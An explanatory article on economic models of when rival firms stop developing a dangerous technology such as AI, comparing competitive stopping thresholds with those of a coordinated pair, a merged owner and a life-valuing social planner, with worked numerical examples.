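# When Competing Firms Stop Developing a Dangerous Technology, Compared with a Coordinated Monopoly

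## When to stop developing a dangerous technology: the question and the basic terms

Each advance in a technology can make it both more profitable for its makers and more dangerous. When rival firms develop it and a disaster would end the profits of all of them, each firm has a reason to stop at some point, but also a reason not to be the only one that stops. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, the heads of two leading AI companies said they were in roughly this position.

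An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate pausing AI development if every other company and country paused too. He replied, "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. In a separate session with Hassabis, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he preferred Hassabis's slower forecast of AI progress to his own and wished the world had five to ten years. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce.

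In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these remarks to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. That goes a little beyond what Amodei said. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), the agreement he called unenforceable was with "geopolitical adversaries", chiefly China, rather than with Google DeepMind, and he was very confident that he and Hassabis could work out a competition between the two of them. Fudenberg and Koh, like Transformer, also credit Amodei with saying that he "would prefer that". Digital Watch and the World Economic Forum, whose transcript was made by speech-recognition software, both attribute the line to Hassabis, who was responding to the hope that AI would take longer, not to a question about a pause. These discrepancies have little effect on the model, whose two players could be states, as Fudenberg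 and Koh note.

The broad question is why coordination is hard and what it would take. More precisely, at what capability level do rivals stop, and how does that level compare with the one that a single owner, or two firms under a binding agreement, would choose? The gap between the two levels is due to rivalry and directly increases the risk of disaster. The question became more pressing during 2026. Semafor reported that Hassabis called for government oversight under which frontier labs could coordinate a slowdown. In September, Amodei proposed slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh's second paper on the subject, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), starts from Amodei's proposal.

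Transformer called the chief executives' situation a prisoner's dilemma. It may be one, but the firms may instead lack only assurance that their rivals will stop. A made-up example with two firms shows the difference. Suppose each firm gets 3 if both stop, 1 if both continue, and 0 if it stops alone. If continuing alone brings 4, each firm does better by continuing whatever its rival does, so both continue and get 1, and only an enforceable contract can bring them to 3. If continuing alone brings only 2, because the firm that continues still runs the whole risk of disaster, a firm that is sure its rival will stop wants to stop as well. Both stopping is then stable without a contract, but so is both continuing, since neither firm wants to stop alone and get 0.

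In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms' incentives can change as the technology advances. A firm continues regardless of what its rival does while the danger is small compared with the profit from the next advance. Once the danger is large enough, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

### Capability, profit and danger

The August 17, 2026 draft of *Racing to Ruin* sets out the model in its simplest form. (MIT Economics' *Working Papers* lists a later version, from November.) Two identical firms raise their capability at the same constant speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Fudenberg and Koh defend this last assumption by arguing that rebuilding teams and infrastructure may cost too much. Because the speed is constant, time spent in development can measure capability, so a firm that stops after six years stays at level 6. A stopping threshold is the level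 at which a firm, or the whole industry, stops. The frontier is the level of the more advanced firm.

A firm's flow profit is what it earns per unit of time. It rises with the firm's own capability and falls with its rival's. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples the firms compete for shares of a prize, and a firm at level x facing a rival at level y gets the share

e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy)),

where γ measures how strongly customers respond to a lead. With γ equal to 1, tied firms get half each, while a firm one level ahead gets 73 percent. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it has already built, though a rival that carries on will eat into those earnings. Development itself costs nothing in the model, so fear of disaster is the only reason to stop.

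The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. While at least one firm is still developing the technology, the rate depends only on the frontier, and both firms face the danger. It drops to zero once both have stopped. A disaster permanently reduces all profits to zero. Fudenberg and Koh have in mind the extinction of the industry, for instance because an AI system improves itself beyond anyone's control. The firms count only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else, so even the best outcome for them may be far too risky for society.

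The probability of disaster depends on the hazard rate added up over time, a total written Λ. The chance of surviving is e^(−Λ), and the chance that disaster has struck is 1 − e^(−Λ). A hazard of 5 percent a year over ten years gives Λ = 0.5, so the chance of survival is 61 percent and the chance of disaster is 39 percent. The chance of disaster is below 50 percent because the hazard in later years matters only if the firms survive the earlier ones. A hazard that rises steadily from zero to 10 percent a year by the end of the tenth year also adds up to 0.5, so it gives the same chance of survival.

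Firms also care less about later profits than about earlier ones. At a discount rate r, a profit that arrives s years from now is worth e^(−rs) times its face value today. Survival enters in exactly the same way, so a firm's expected payoff is

U = ∫ e^(−rs − Λ(s)) π(s) ds,

the sum over all future dates s of the flow profit π(s), scaled down once for the wait and once for the chance that nobody is left to collect it.

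The formula shows why a firm that cares only about money would stop. With a discount rate of 5 percent and no danger, a firm that earns a flow profit of 1 a year forever is worth 1/0.05 = 20. With a permanent hazard of 5 percent a year, it is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.05) = 10. Ending the danger doubles the firm's value, so the firm gains from developing further only if that would add more value than ending the danger.

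### A fixed danger level in an unknown place

The assumption that the danger ends as soon as development stops makes sense if a fixed but unknown level of capability triggers the disaster. Levels that the frontier has already passed are safe, because otherwise the disaster would have happened there. Only advancing the frontier is dangerous, so stopping is safe, and so is catching up to the leader. Fudenberg and Koh observe in their July draft that the risk does not depend on how far the second firm is behind the leader.

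The hazard rate then measures how likely the trigger is to lie in the next small step, given that it did not lie in any earlier one. If F(x) is the probability that the trigger lies at or below level x, and f(x) is the corresponding density, then

λ(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x)).

Suppose the trigger is equally likely to lie anywhere between level 0 and level 20. At the start, the hazard is 1/20, or 5 percent per level. If the firms reach level 10 safely, the trigger must lie in the remaining 10 levels, so the hazard is 1/10. At level 15, it is 1/5. The hazard rises because fewer possible locations remain, not because the trigger has moved or the technology has changed.

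A constant hazard corresponds to an exponential distribution, with F(x) = 1 − e^(−λx). The density is λe^(−λx), the chance of reaching level x unharmed is e^(−λx), and their ratio is λ at every level. The firms therefore learn nothing about the danger ahead from having survived so far. If λ is 5 percent, the trigger is on average 20 levels away at the start, and still 20 levels away on average if the firms reach level 50 unharmed.

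Fudenberg and Koh allow the hazard to rise or stay constant, but not to fall. Suppose there is an even chance that the technology carries a hazard of 10 percent per level and an even chance that it is harmless. The expected hazard starts at 5 percent, but ten levels without a disaster make the harmless case more likely and lower the expected hazard to about 2.7 percent. Firms would then have good reason to grow bolder as they went, but the model excludes this case.

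### Equilibrium, and what older theories supply

An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each firm, such that no firm gains by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. In a contest that unfolds over time, a firm's equilibrium plan can include a threat that it would never carry out. Economists therefore usually require the plans to remain an equilibrium from every point the contest could reach, including points it never reaches if every firm follows its plan. This requirement is called subgame perfection. The usual way to find such plans is backward induction, which means working out what firms would do at the last decision, then what they would do just before it, knowing what comes next, and so on back to the start.

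The theory of patent races is one of the two older theories behind the stopping models. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) considers two firms that pay for research until one of them makes a patentable discovery. A firm's chance of discovery rises with its experience, and one firm has a small head start. The research is worth doing for one firm alone, but if both stay in to the end, both lose money on average.

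If firms could bind themselves, the follower (the firm that started later) might commit to staying in no matter what, and the leader would have to leave, but without a way to bind itself, the follower cannot make that commitment credible. Both firms gain experience at the same pace, so the leader is the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even if its rival never leaves. From then on the leader will stay, and the follower can only lose by staying, so it leaves. Because the follower foresees this, any head start, however small, makes it drop out at the very beginning rather than spend money before leaving.

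The outcome depends on how quickly each firm can observe the other's research effort. When there is a delay, a follower can overtake the leader before the leader reacts, and both may compete hard. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the competition disappears again as the delay shrinks to zero. Delays matter just as much when a firm is trying to observe its rival's decision to stop.

In patent-race models, rivals hurry because the first to finish takes most of the reward. The payoff formula in these models resembles the one above, with discounting and a hazard in the same exponent, but their hazard is the chance of a discovery, and each firm's research adds to it. In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard is the chance of ruin and depends only on the frontier.

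The second theory, the war of attrition, explains why nobody gives way first. Fudenberg and Koh trace it to the biologist John Maynard Smith in 1974, and describe the exit of firms from declining industries as closely related to their own model. In such a war, two firms compete in a market that has room for only one. Both lose money while both remain, and each hopes the other will leave. In the simplest textbook version, the survivor wins a prize of 100, and each firm loses 10 a year until one leaves. In the equilibrium where both firms follow the same strategy, each quits at random at a rate of 10 percent a year. At that rate, a firm's expected gain from staying equals its expected losses. The first exit comes after five years on average, and the two firms' combined losses by then average 100, the full value of the prize.

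Neither the theory of patent races nor that of wars of attrition includes a disaster that harms every firm. The loser of a patent race forfeits what it spent and carries on with other business, and a firm that quits a war of attrition stops its own losses. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops remains exposed to the disaster for as long as its rival continues, and it falls behind in the market in the meantime. The same disaster would also destroy the firm that continues, which gives that firm a reason to stop after its rival does that a firm in a patent race lacks.

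### What exactly the firms choose

People use the word "race" for several different decisions. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm decides how far to go. Care cannot lower the danger at each capability level, so the only protection is to stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms face the same broad question but can slow down, pause and resume while safety research advances.

Other models concern how much safety a developer gives up for speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. In their model, the danger depends on how the firms divide their effort between speed and safety. If the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Fudenberg and Koh point out that developers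 in this kind of model decide only once, so they cannot watch a rival and respond.

A third decision is when to release a technology that is ready, or nearly ready, for use. Stafford and colleagues (2022), cited by Fudenberg and Koh, modelled a race to deploy a risky technology in which a firm can learn more by waiting. Waiting has no such benefit in *Racing to Ruin*, because the hazard is a known function of capability and comes from developing the technology, not from using it. In that model, a company that finished a dangerous system but never used it would still have run the whole risk.

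The differences matter for policy. Letting firms see immediately when a rival has stopped may help a great deal if no firm wants to stop first. It does little to prevent a developer from skipping safety tests to save a month, because rivals see a firm still at work whether or not the developer runs the tests.

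## Where a single decision-maker would stop

Suppose a firm has reached some level of capability and no rival will react to what it does. It can stop now, or develop a little longer and then stop. If it stops now, the danger ends and it earns its present flow profit π forever, which is worth π/r at a discount rate r.

Suppose instead that it develops for a further short time h. Meanwhile it still earns π, because it goes on selling what it already has. Its later profit will be higher by the fraction Gh, where G is the proportional growth rate of profit as capability rises (the derivative of log profit). But the firm survives to collect that profit only with probability 1 − λh, and it has to wait h for it. Developing a little longer is therefore worth

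πh + (1 − rh)(1 − λh)(1 + Gh) · π/r.

Multiplying this out, and dropping terms in h² and h³ because h is short, gives

π/r + (G − λ)h · π/r.

The firm gains by continuing as long as G, the growth of log profit, exceeds the hazard rate λ. It stops at the first level where G no longer exceeds λ.

The firm in the previous section that earned 1 a year was worth 20 at a discount rate of 5 percent. Suppose each level of development takes a year, raises profit by 12 percent, and carries a 5 percent hazard. Developing for another tenth of a year then adds 1.2 percent to all later profit, which is worth 0.24. It also brings a 0.5 percent chance of losing everything, which is an expected loss of 0.10, so the firm keeps developing. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the firm would be worth only 10, but it would still keep developing because the gain and the expected loss would both halve, to 0.12 and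 0.05.

The discount rate does not affect the decision to stop. The gain from development is a permanent rise in the firm's income and the loss is the permanent end of that income, so discounting reduces both by the same proportion. Development also doesn't delay any income, because the firm keeps selling and pays nothing for research. The discount rate would matter if some danger remained after development ended.

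Impatience has no effect on how far the firm goes. An owner who plans centuries ahead stops at the same capability level as one who plans a quarter ahead. The excessive risk-taking that Fudenberg and Koh find requires neither impatience nor a taste for gambling. The size of the profit doesn't matter either, because doubling profit at every capability level would double both the firm's potential gain and its potential loss.

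Comparing the two rates at one moment is enough to decide whether to stop, but only if they cross once. If profit growth could fall below the hazard and later rise far above it, a firm might sensibly keep developing while the hazard was higher. Fudenberg and Koh rule this out by assuming that, for a firm at the frontier, profit growth minus the hazard always falls as the firm's capability rises.

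### What "monopoly" can mean

Fudenberg and Koh's monopolist is a firm whose rival never advances beyond the starting level, so unlike an ordinary monopolist, it still has a competitor to take customers from. The firm stops at the monopoly threshold, the level where its profit growth against that rival equals the hazard.

Their contest for shares of a prize shows how much this matters. Let the prize itself grow with a firm's own capability at a rate β. A firm at level x with a rival at level 0 then has a profit growth of

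β + γ/(e^(γx) + 1),

where γ is again the strength of customers' response to a lead. The second term is the gain from customers still leaving the rival. With β at 10 percent and γ at 1, profit growth is 60 percent per level at the start, 22 percent at level 2 and 11 percent at level 5, by which point the rival has hardly any customers left to lose.

Two equal firms that can bind themselves to stop together face a different calculation. Each one's profit rises with its own capability and falls with the other's, and under the agreement both capabilities rise at once. Fudenberg and Koh write down the payoff from racing to a common level and then stopping, as a yardstick for what two firms lose by delay. Its derivative gives the coordinated threshold, the level where

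hazard rate = effect of own capability on log profit + effect of the rival's capability on log profit.

The last term is negative. In the prize contest, the two effects for tied firms are β + γ/2 and −γ/2, which sum to β. With the same numbers, a firm's own progress adds 60 percent per level, its rival's progress subtracts 50 percent, and the pair should accept a hazard of no more than 10 percent. How strongly customers respond to a lead doesn't affect this limit, because neither firm ever gets a lead.

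A firm that is level with its rival but assumes the rival will advance no further counts the whole 60 percent. In their July draft, Fudenberg and Koh described such a firm as persistently and mistakenly believing that its rival is about to stop. The firm continues to the frozen-rival threshold, where the hazard equals the effect of its own capability alone. Because these two cancel at that level, a coordinated pair that went on together would be left with only the harm each firm does to the other, and would have done better to stop earlier. The coordinated threshold is therefore lower than the frozen-rival threshold whenever one firm's progress hurts the other and the frozen-rival threshold is above zero.

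The monopoly threshold can be higher or lower than the coordinated one. In the prize contest, the coordinated pair stops first, because Fudenberg and Koh's monopolist is still winning customers and the pair is not. In another of their examples, the pair goes further if a rival's progress raises the proportional return on a firm's own progress strongly enough. With one choice of numbers that the example allows and a constant hazard of 30 percent, the monopolist stops at about level 1.9 and the pair at about 2.2. The monopoly threshold is therefore a poor measure of what cooperation would achieve, though it is a lower bound on how far competitors go, which is how Fudenberg and Koh use it.

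Unlike two firms under a stopping agreement, a merged owner can set output for both laboratories jointly and can leave one of them idle. In an example in Fudenberg and Koh's appendix, two firms choose how much to produce (Cournot competition). Demand falls in a straight line from a maximum price a, and the unit cost c falls from c₀ at a rate k per level of technology. Each of two tied firms earns a profit proportional to (a − c)²/9. A merged owner would restrict output and earn (a − c)²/4 on the same scale, an eighth more than the two firms' combined profit.

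A merged firm's profit would be an eighth higher than the competing firms' combined profit at every capability level, so it would grow at the same rate. The merger would raise prices, but development would stop at the same point as under the stopping agreement. This result depends on the straight-line demand curve and would not hold in every market, but it shows that market power over prices and restraint in development are separate matters. The table gives the profit growth that each decision-maker compares with the hazard rate.

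| Who decides | Contest for a prize | Market with falling costs |
|---|---|---|
| Firm whose rival is stuck at level 0 (monopoly threshold) | β + γ/(e^(γx) + 1) | 4kc/(a + c₀ − 2c) |
| Two equal firms under a binding agreement (coordinated threshold) | β | 2kc/(a − c) |
| Merged owner selling a single product | β | 2kc/(a − c) |
| Firm that assumes its equal will advance no further (frozen-rival threshold) | β + γ/2 | 4kc/(a − c) |

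In the market with falling costs, rivalry exactly doubles the hazard that a firm will accept at any given cost when it is level with its rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example of a constant hazard in this market, their monopolist would develop the technology, while a coordinated pair would not develop it at all.

In the basic model, the danger depends only on the frontier and a second laboratory costs nothing, so idling one changes nothing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which the hazard rises with the number of firms still developing. A merged owner with one active laboratory would then face less danger at each level than a pair with two, so under the same stopping rule it would go further. Its total risk need not be lower. If profit growth is constant and the hazard rises exponentially, the total risk is somewhat higher, because the owner starts at a lower hazard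 than the pair but continues until it reaches the same one.

Other work on AI competition measures rivalry against a joint owner rather than a backward rival. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), for example, compares the timing of AI releases with the timing that would maximise the firms' joint profit. This is a sensible way to measure the damage done by rivalry, but it leaves out everyone who is not a shareholder.

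### A planner who counts lives

Economists work out what would be best for society by imagining a social planner, a decision-maker who cares about everyone's welfare. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considered how long such a planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. The calculation also appears in the earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

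Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−λT). One more year brings growth of g in everybody's consumption and a chance λ of losing everybody's life. To compare the two, Jones uses the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, written v(c). In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, judging by the risks people accept for money, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. The planner stops at the consumption level c* where

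v(c*) = g/λ.

Population and the discount rate both cancel, for the same reason that the discount rate cancelled for the firm.

The firm's rule is a special case of the planner's. Jones notes that v would equal 1 if utility rose linearly with consumption, and the planner would then stop where growth equals the hazard. A profit-maximising firm is in that position, since it can lose only its income. At a growth rate of 10 percent, it accepts a hazard of up to 10 percent a year, while a planner with v at 6 accepts less than 1.7 percent.

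As people grow richer, v rises, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How quickly it rises depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At 2 or more, utility has a ceiling. Jones combined growth of 10 percent a year with a hazard of 1 percent, so the planner runs the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. With a coefficient of 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. It reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher. With a coefficient of 1, reaching 10 takes 40 years and a 55-fold rise in consumption.

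Jones's other model has a single gamble at the start instead of a yearly hazard. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average. The table gives the results of both models.

| Risk aversion | Years of use at 1% hazard a year | Total risk accepted | One-off risk accepted for 10% growth | One-off risk accepted for infinite consumption | One-off risk accepted for 10% growth and half the mortality |
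|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for one-off risks) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The planner goes from reckless in the first row to cautious in the second. With a coefficient of 2, the planner accepts little risk even in exchange for infinite consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar result from a related model, in which a planner with a coefficient above 1 tolerates very little extinction risk however much AI speeds up growth. Longer lives make a cautious planner willing to accept more risk because they are the same kind of good as survival. If AI halves ordinary mortality, so that people live for 200 years on average, a cautious planner accepts a risk of more than one in four.

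These figures are illustrations, since Jones made up the hazards. If the yearly hazard is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio g/λ is 5, below today's v of 6, and the planner shuts the AI down at once whatever the coefficient. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, and a planner who agreed would be more cautious than the one in the table.

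### When standing still is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that stopping development does not make a society safe. If existing technology carries some hazard every year, as nuclear weapons do, a society that stops developing keeps that hazard forever, and over a long enough time disaster becomes certain. The society has a chance of lasting only if it reaches a state in which the hazard falls towards zero. If further development leads to such a state, developing faster reduces the time spent in dangerous states on the way.

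They think it may lie ahead because safety is a luxury. In their model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up to lower the hazard. A poor society gives up nothing, and the hazard rises as technology advances. As the society grows richer, it has more to lose and misses the consumption less, so it gives up more and more, and the hazard falls. Civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if risk aversion is above 1, the same threshold as in Jones's results. In their numerical example, the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

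This concerns a different danger, so it does not overturn the firm's stopping rule. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes state hazard, which comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, from step hazard, which comes from advancing to a stronger one. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. Fudenberg and Koh's basic model and Jones's yearly hazard include only step hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that stopping altogether is safest with this kind of danger, and that in Jones's model the speed of development before the stop does not affect total risk.

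Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their case for speed applies to technology as a whole. If a dangerous technology speeds up but the tools that protect against it do not, the chance of survival can fall, in one of their examples to zero. They are therefore not arguing against slowing a single technology while the rest of science carries on. In the December 2025 version, they object to studies in which stagnation is perfectly safe, because if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero.

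### What the owners leave out

Two firms that coordinate or merge no longer harm each other through rivalry, but they still count only their combined lost profits and leave out any loss of life.

An example using the basic rule shows how much this omission matters. Suppose a technology yields $1 trillion a year to its makers and customers together, and that this sum and the makers' profit both grow by 10 percent per level. The makers stop when the hazard reaches 10 percent. Now suppose the lives of about 340 million Americans are also at stake. At Jones's value of $250,000 per person per year, those lives are worth $85 trillion a year, or 85 times the technology's yearly yield. Another level still adds only $100 billion a year, so a planner would stop at a hazard of about 0.12 percent. Counting lives in the rest of the world would lower that further.

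Leaving customers' savings out of the calculation may matter much less. In the market with falling costs, the customers' benefit is a fixed multiple of the merged owner's profit, so the two grow at the same rate. A planner who counted customers' savings but not their lives would therefore stop where the owner does. The planner and the owner stop at different points only because the planner also counts lives.

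A coordinated monopoly could also stop too soon for society. It counts only the benefits it can charge for, and a technology might keep curing diseases after it had stopped adding much to profit. With v at 6, the planner in Jones's yearly model accepts a hazard of one sixth of consumption growth, so the owner stops too early only if society's consumption would grow more than six times as fast as the owner's profit. Large gains in life expectancy would make that condition easier to meet. If the danger could kill everyone and the benefits mostly pass through the market, the monopoly is more likely to stop too late than too early.

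Merging the rivals can therefore remove one cause of excessive risk but not another. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that trade safety for speed. They likewise find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, as can other measures, such as regulating the firms' resources and cautious entry by a public developer.

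## Where two competitors stop when each sees the other at once

In the simplest version of the contest, each firm learns immediately when the other stops, and both know how profit and danger depend on capability. They have no binding contract. Each firm plans the capability level at which it will stop if its rival keeps going, and how it will respond to each level at which its rival might stop first. A firm may choose its stopping level at random, but the choice cannot depend on what its rival does at the same instant.

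Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game, the frontier ends up no lower than the monopoly threshold and no higher than the frozen-rival threshold. Rivals who can see each other therefore stop if the upper threshold is finite, but they may go much further than a coordinated pair would.

### Why neither firm passes the frozen-rival threshold

At the frozen-rival threshold, a tied firm's profit growth equals the hazard rate, so a firm that believed its rival would advance no further would stop there. That belief is too optimistic while both firms are racing, because the rival would keep pace and lose no customers. The threshold can serve as a ceiling because no accurate view of the firm's prospects could be more favourable than that one.

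The proof works backwards from the last decision, when the frontier has reached the threshold and only one firm is still developing because its rival stopped there or earlier. For this firm the belief is true. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's own progress raises its profit by no greater a proportion when its rival is behind than when its rival is level. When the rival is level, proportional profit growth equals the hazard at the threshold and is lower than the hazard beyond it. The lone firm therefore stops.

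Suppose both firms are still developing when they reach the threshold. If one stops, the other sees this, is then the only firm still developing, and stops too. The firm that stopped first does not fall behind and keeps a safe income permanently. If it continued instead, the best case would be that its rival did not advance, and even then the extra profit would not make up for the danger. If the rival also advanced, it would take customers from the firm and could prolong the danger. Stopping is therefore better for each firm, so neither develops past the threshold in any equilibrium.

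In the made-up assurance example in the first section, it was stable for both firms to continue, because a firm that stopped would have stopped alone. That outcome disappears here because, at the ceiling, one firm's decision to stop changes what its rival wants to do, and the rival learns of it at once. This argument fails if the rival learns of the decision slowly or if a firm doubts that its rival will respond sensibly.

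Fudenberg and Koh extend the argument to any number of firms. With three, a firm that stops at the ceiling leaves two still developing, and each of those knows that if it stops too, the last firm will want to stop. The proof also holds if every active firm adds to the hazard. The ceiling is then where a tied firm's profit growth equals the hazard that one firm creates alone, because the last active firm faces only that hazard. A second active firm can therefore make development up to the ceiling much more dangerous without lowering the ceiling.

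The ceiling limits competition only if the hazard eventually exceeds the growth rate of profit. In the contest for a prize described earlier, a tied firm's profit grows at a constant rate. If the hazard is constant and lower than that rate, the frozen-rival threshold is infinite, so the theorem doesn't rule out any stopping point.

### Why development reaches at least the monopoly threshold

The lower bound comes from the firm that stops last. Its rival has reached level 0 or higher, while the monopolist's rival is stuck at level 0. Under the same assumption, this firm's profit therefore grows at least as fast as the monopolist's, so it would still be developing if the monopolist would.

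The frontier could then end lower only if both firms stopped at exactly the same moment. But either firm could wait an instant, see that its rival had stopped for good, and continue alone. It would lose almost nothing by waiting and would gain a valuable lead. Choosing stopping levels at random does not help, because two independent choices coincide with positive probability only if both firms assign positive probability to the same level, and each firm would rather shift that probability to a slightly higher level.

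An unenforceable promise to stop early fails for the same reason. A firm that has stopped cannot restart, so if it keeps the promise, its rival can go ahead without fear of being followed.

### A contest for a prize, in numbers

In one example contest that Fudenberg and Koh plot, the prize grows by 30 percent per level (β = 0.3) and customers respond to a lead with strength γ = 1. The hazard rate at level x is 0.2e^(0.4x), so it starts at 20 percent per level and grows exponentially. They chose these numbers for illustration, not as estimates for any real technology.

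A coordinated pair stops when the hazard reaches β, or 0.3. Solving 0.2e^(0.4x) = 0.3 gives x = ln(1.5)/0.4, which is about 1.01. A tied firm that assumes a frozen rival accepts a hazard of β + γ/2, or 0.8, and stops at ln(4)/0.4, about 3.47. The monopoly threshold has no neat formula, but the two sides of

0.3 + 1/(e^x + 1) = 0.2e^(0.4x)

meet at about 1.91.

The cumulative hazard up to level x is 0.5(e^(0.4x) − 1), which determines the chance of disaster on the way to each threshold. Fudenberg and Koh plot the monopoly and frozen-rival thresholds. The coordinated threshold and the chances of disaster are calculated from the model's formulas.

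| Threshold | Level | Hazard rate there | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 1.01 | 30% | 22% |
| Monopoly | 1.91 | 43% | 44% |
| Frozen-rival | 3.47 | 80% | 78% |

With these numbers, both competitors go all the way to 3.47, which lowers the value of both firms. If the prize starts at 1 a year, each firm earns 0.5 a year at the outset and, at the 10 percent discount rate that Fudenberg and Koh use, would be worth 5 if neither ever developed the technology.

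| What the firms do | Value to each firm at the outset |
|---|---|
| Neither develops the technology | 5.00 |
| Both stop at 1.01 | 5.27 |
| One stops at 1.01 and the other responds as it likes | 1.88 for the firm that stops, 7.05 for its rival |
| Both stop at 3.47 | 3.64 |

Competition leaves each firm 27 percent worse off than if neither had started. Both would prefer to stop together at 1.01, but if one stopped there alone, its rival would continue to about 2.34 and take 79 percent of the market. The firm that stopped would still be exposed to the danger while its rival continued, and the total chance of disaster would be 54 percent.

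The four outcomes after level 1.01 form a prisoner's dilemma. Continuing has a higher payoff for a firm whether its rival stops (7.05 against 5.27) or continues (3.64 against 1.88). Immediately seeing that a rival has stopped does not help at that level, because the best response is to continue and take the lead. At level 3.47 the problem becomes an assurance game, in which each firm prefers to stop if the other does, and seeing each other at once solves it. But by then the firms have already run a 78 percent risk of disaster.

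In this example, competition for customers accounts for the whole difference between 1.01 and 3.47. If customers ignored leads (γ = 0), all three thresholds would be 1.01. Shared danger alone does not raise the ceiling, because a firm that stops at the ceiling makes its rival stop too, which ends the danger the firm faces.

Shared danger matters more in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models how fast laboratories develop AI. Each laboratory counts only its own fraction of the hazard. In the calibrated example, removing the contest alone would eliminate about 91 percent of the extra risk that racing adds over coordination. If the laboratories already counted the whole hazard, removing the contest would eliminate only about 39 percent of that original extra risk. The contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects, so the share due to either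 one depends on which is removed first.

### Stopping together or apart

Although the two firms are identical, they need not stop at the same level. Fudenberg and Koh show that in every equilibrium outcome, either both firms stop together at the ceiling or they stop at different levels, both below it.

The two firms cannot stop together anywhere below the ceiling, because each would wait an instant and then go ahead alone. One firm also cannot stop early while the other continues to the ceiling, because it would lose customers without shortening the race and would have done better to continue as well.

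A firm can benefit from stopping early only by making its rival stop sooner. The rival continues alone until its growing lead leaves too few customers to win. The lower the level at which the first firm stopped, the sooner the rival reaches that point. The firm that stops first gives up market share to shorten the period of danger.

Let L(s) be the value to a firm of stopping first at level s, given that its rival responds in its own interest, and let F(s) be the value to the rival. F(s) is greater than L(s) below the ceiling, because both firms face the same danger and the rival ends up with the better technology. The two values are equal at the ceiling. Both firms stop together at the ceiling in every equilibrium if and only if L is higher there than at every earlier level.

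The "if" part is not obvious, because a firm that would prefer to reach the ceiling might still stop early for fear that its rival will stop first at some later level, when the extra danger has made even the better role worth less. This fear justifies stopping at x₀ only if there is a later level x₁ at which the rival might stop and F(x₁) is no more than L(x₀).

But the rival would then get only L(x₁), which is lower still, so it would stop at x₁ only if it feared something worse at a later level x₂. Each threat depends on a later one, and the value of stopping first falls at every step. The levels cannot converge to a point below the ceiling, because F and L would have to be equal there. If they converge to the ceiling, L must have fallen along the way, which contradicts the condition that L is highest at the ceiling. The chain of threats therefore cannot exist, and neither firm stops early.

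In the numerical example, the value of stopping first is 1.04 at level 0, 1.88 at level 1.01, 2.68 at level 2, 3.38 at level 3 and 3.64 at the ceiling. Because this value keeps rising up to the ceiling, the firms reach it together.

If customers respond more strongly to a lead, with γ at 2 and the other numbers unchanged, the ceiling rises to 4.68, but both firms stop before reaching it. In the equilibrium where both expect a particular firm to stop first, that firm stops at about 3.92 and its rival at about 4.17. The firm that stops first keeps 38 percent of the market and earns 43 percent less than its rival. It still prefers this to continuing, because if it continued, its rival would go further too.

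Firms stop at different levels when falling behind does more harm, because a firm that stops earlier leads its rival to stop earlier too. When customers are very sensitive, even a small lead wins most of those worth winning, so the leader soon has little reason to continue. Near the ceiling, with γ at 1, stopping a hundredth of a level earlier makes the rival stop 0.0044 of a level earlier, less than the 0.0062 needed to make the sacrifice worthwhile. With γ at 2, the rival stops 0.0066 of a level earlier, more than the 0.0057 needed.

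If κ is the growth rate of the hazard, the same calculation shows that stopping just below the ceiling pays when

(γ/2)³ > κ(β + γ/2)².

With β at 0.3 and κ at 0.4, this happens once γ exceeds about 1.54. Fudenberg and Koh solved for the equilibrium at selected values and report a switch at about 1.8.

The model does not determine which firm stops first. Each firm would rather stop second, and there is an equilibrium with either firm stopping first. The outcome therefore depends on what each firm expects the other to do, even though each can see everything the other does.

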